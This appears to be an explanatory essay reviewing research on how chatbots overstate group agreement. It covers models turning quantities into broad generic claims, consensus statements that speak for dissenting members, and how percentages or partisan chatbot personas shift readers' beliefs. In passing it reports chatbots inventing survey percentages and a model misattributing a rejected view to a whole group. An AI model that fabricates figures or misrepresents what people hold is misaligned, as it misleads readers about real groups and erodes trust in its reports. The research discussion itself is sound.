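| Summaries with a broad claim, out of 100 | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

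For full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that experts wrote for a medical journal's review service.

The researchers judged each summary against its source, so a summary could count as too broad even if its claim was true. They ran their tests no later than March 2025, and later models may behave differently. Among the models tested, however, the newer ones tended to do worse.

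In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may have learned to overgeneralise from their training texts, since human experts do it too. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Both explanations would also apply to statements about what a group believes. A rater who wants a clear answer might well prefer "Orrenites believe" to a sentence with a percentage, a date and a note about undecided members.

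Peters and Chin-Yee recommend prompts that require summaries in the past tense. They also suggest that programmers set a low temperature, because the odds of a broad claim were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. A user who wants to know about a group can adapt this advice by asking for the percentage, the survey and its year instead of just asking the model to be accurate. That helps only if the model has the figures. Chatbots often describe a group without a source, and may then invent a percentage when asked for one.

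### When "we believe" doesn't include everyone

A model can also make a group look too united even when its input includes every member's opinion. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that a small group would accept. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then rated statements the model wrote from those opinions.

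In one of the paper's examples, three participants considered whether to lower speed limits. The first said yes, the second was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones reduced, and the third thought the limits mainly fine. The model's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It included some of the first participant's reasons by mentioning better enforcement and education about pollution, but it attributed to all three a conclusion that the first had rejected.

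People generally liked the statements. They preferred the best one to the best opinion by another group member 65 percent of the time. In 41 percent of the cases where a question had divided the group, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

The word "we" in the statements also covered people whose opinions the model had never seen. The researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone, and those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

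Bakker and colleagues warn that "a consensus might be presented as reflecting a unanimous view", which would misrepresent the minority, and that someone could use the consensus to justify actions the group never supported. When members rate the statement, as they did in this study, its publisher can prevent this simply by printing the result beside it, for example "four of five participants agreed". A summary of 2,000 public comments usually has no such ratings, because nobody asks the commenters whether they accept it.

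### Percentages can influence opinions

Adding numbers to an answer can push readers towards the majority view. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary, one giving the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed and the other describing the discussion in prose. The percentages made participants conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, which reduced how much participants changed their opinions.

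An undecided Orrenite who reads that 55 percent of the church favours remarriage may therefore start to favour it too. It can be reasonable to take other people's opinions into account, but so small a majority gives hardly any reason to adopt its view.

If people conform to whatever majority they perceive, that is a reason to use percentages carefully, but probably not to leave them out. A generic statement that readers take to mean 95 percent could then influence them more than an accurate figure of 55 percent. Govers and colleagues' experiment compared percentages with prose and with the comments alone, not with generics, so it doesn't settle whether this happens. It also concerned anonymous commenters, and people who learn what a church or party thinks may react differently depending on whether they belong to it.

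The result for prose summaries suggests that an answer can also make people look more divided than they are. A chatbot's list of positions, with a paragraph for each, has much the same form as those summaries, so it could lead readers to overestimate the size of a small minority. An answer could contain both errors if it presented two groups as equal in size and each group as unanimous.

### The case for naming who holds a view

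Leaving groups out of an answer would avoid these problems, but readers would keep their existing beliefs about the groups, which are often wrong. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) cites a survey that asked Americans to estimate what share of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The average guess was 37 percent, and the actual figure was 67 percent.

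A statement about what a group believes makes a reader's estimate more accurate if the share it suggests is closer to the truth than the reader's earlier estimate. Someone who believes the average guess, that 37 percent of Americans support a carbon tax, is 30 points too low. If this person reads "Americans support a carbon tax" and takes it to mean 95 percent, the new estimate is 28 points too high, which is slightly better. A reader who assumes that Orrenites are evenly divided is only 5 points off, and the same kind of sentence could increase that error to 40 points. Stating the actual percentage would correct both readers.

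Several experiments have used survey results to correct people's beliefs about the other party. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* describes the usual method, in which participants guess how many of their opponents support something extreme, such as political violence, and then see the real survey result. This tends to make their beliefs more accurate, and in some studies it also reduces their own support for extreme actions. One successful version used no figures, only sentences of the form "Most Republicans said they would never support" a given action. Such a sentence attributes a view to a named group, but it isn't a generic, because it uses "most" and reports what people said in a survey.

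However, some studies found that the corrections had no effect on people's own attitudes. In an experiment by Druckman, the effect of a correction disappeared when a note about the uncertainty of opinion polls followed it. An honest report of a survey often needs such a note, so a chatbot that includes one may undo the correction's effect.

The same paper's own experiment tested whether it helps to show how much a party's members disagree. The researchers gave 483 Democrats and Republicans different charts of the other party's real views on violence and undemocratic practices. One chart showed only the average, another added a bar for the range that covered 75 percent of members, and a third showed the full distribution of answers as dots. The dots were the most effective correction, and the people who saw them remembered the other party's views most accurately. The range was less effective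 than the average alone. The researchers had expected any information about disagreement to weaken the correction.

So readers can learn that a group is divided and still correct their beliefs about it, if the division is easy to see. A chatbot could replace the dots with a phrase such as "55 of every 100 members", though the experiment tested only charts.

Conversations with chatbots can also change how people see a group. In research by Lira Luttges and colleagues, participants became more accurate about the other party after ten minutes with a chatbot that posed as one of its members, but there was no control group for that result. The researchers did use a control group when they measured how warmly 679 Democrats felt towards Republicans. Those who had talked to the "Republican" gave an average rating of 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had discussed cats and dogs with a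 chatbot or played a computer game. An analysis of the conversations suggests that the main difference was information, because the partisan chatbots said far more that contradicted stereotypes but weren't consistently friendlier. In a later experiment, most of the extra warmth had gone after a week.

These results support the argument that attributions can inform people, but they don't show that attributions are safe. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a member of their own party or the other, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Before and after the conversation, participants estimated on a 100-point scale how much each party would agree with their opinion.

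| Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them | Right after the conversation | At least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Other party's chatbot agreed: distance from the other party | 11.3 points smaller | No significant difference |
| Own party's chatbot disagreed: distance from own party | 5.4 points larger | 3.9 points larger |

The researchers present this as a way to reduce polarisation. But they assigned the chatbot's opinion at random, regardless of how common it was in the party. A single imaginary Republican changed what people believed about Republicans, at least for a while. A chatbot could just as easily spread a false belief about a group as correct one, and readers who know little about the group couldn't tell which had happened.

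### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have shown readers a chatbot's answer about what a group believes and then asked them what share of the group agrees. In one of the closest studies, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), readers' own opinions moved towards the position in an AI summary, especially when it was at the top of the page. In another, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) studied what people write after reading a summary. Kim and colleagues asked where a party stands, but a reader could place the average Democrat correctly and still be wrong about how many Democrats disagree.

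There is fairly solid evidence that people read generic statements as nearly universal, and that language models tend to replace quantities with generic statements. Together, these findings suggest that generic statements in chatbot answers make groups look more united than they are. This is still an inference, because neither finding comes from people reading a chatbot's account of a real group's opinions.

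A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write one answer to a contested question and change only the attribution. Different sets of readers would see the views attributed to "members", to "many members", to a percentage of members with its source, to the group's official teaching, or to no group. A sixth set would see no answer. All readers would then estimate how many of every 100 members hold the view, with a small payment for accuracy. If estimates typically vary by about 25 points around their average, about 400 readers in each of the six sets, or 2,400 in total, would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points.

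The test should include questions on which the share of members who agree is about 55, 75 and 95 percent, because a general statement that misleads readers about a divided group may be harmless for a united one. It should also include familiar, unfamiliar and invented groups, to find out whether readers are misled less about groups they know. Readers should give their own opinion before and after reading the statement or percentage, since the percentage could improve their guesses about the group while also moving their own opinions towards the majority's. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a similar pair of questions. It asked 72 people for their own priorities and what they thought their community's were, before they tried an AI tool for public consultation.

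The inference would be confirmed if people who read the generic statement estimated more agreement within closely divided groups than people who saw no answer. If this happened only with invented groups, we could learn little about Democrats or Catholics from the research on lorches, and generics would matter mainly for groups that most readers have never met.
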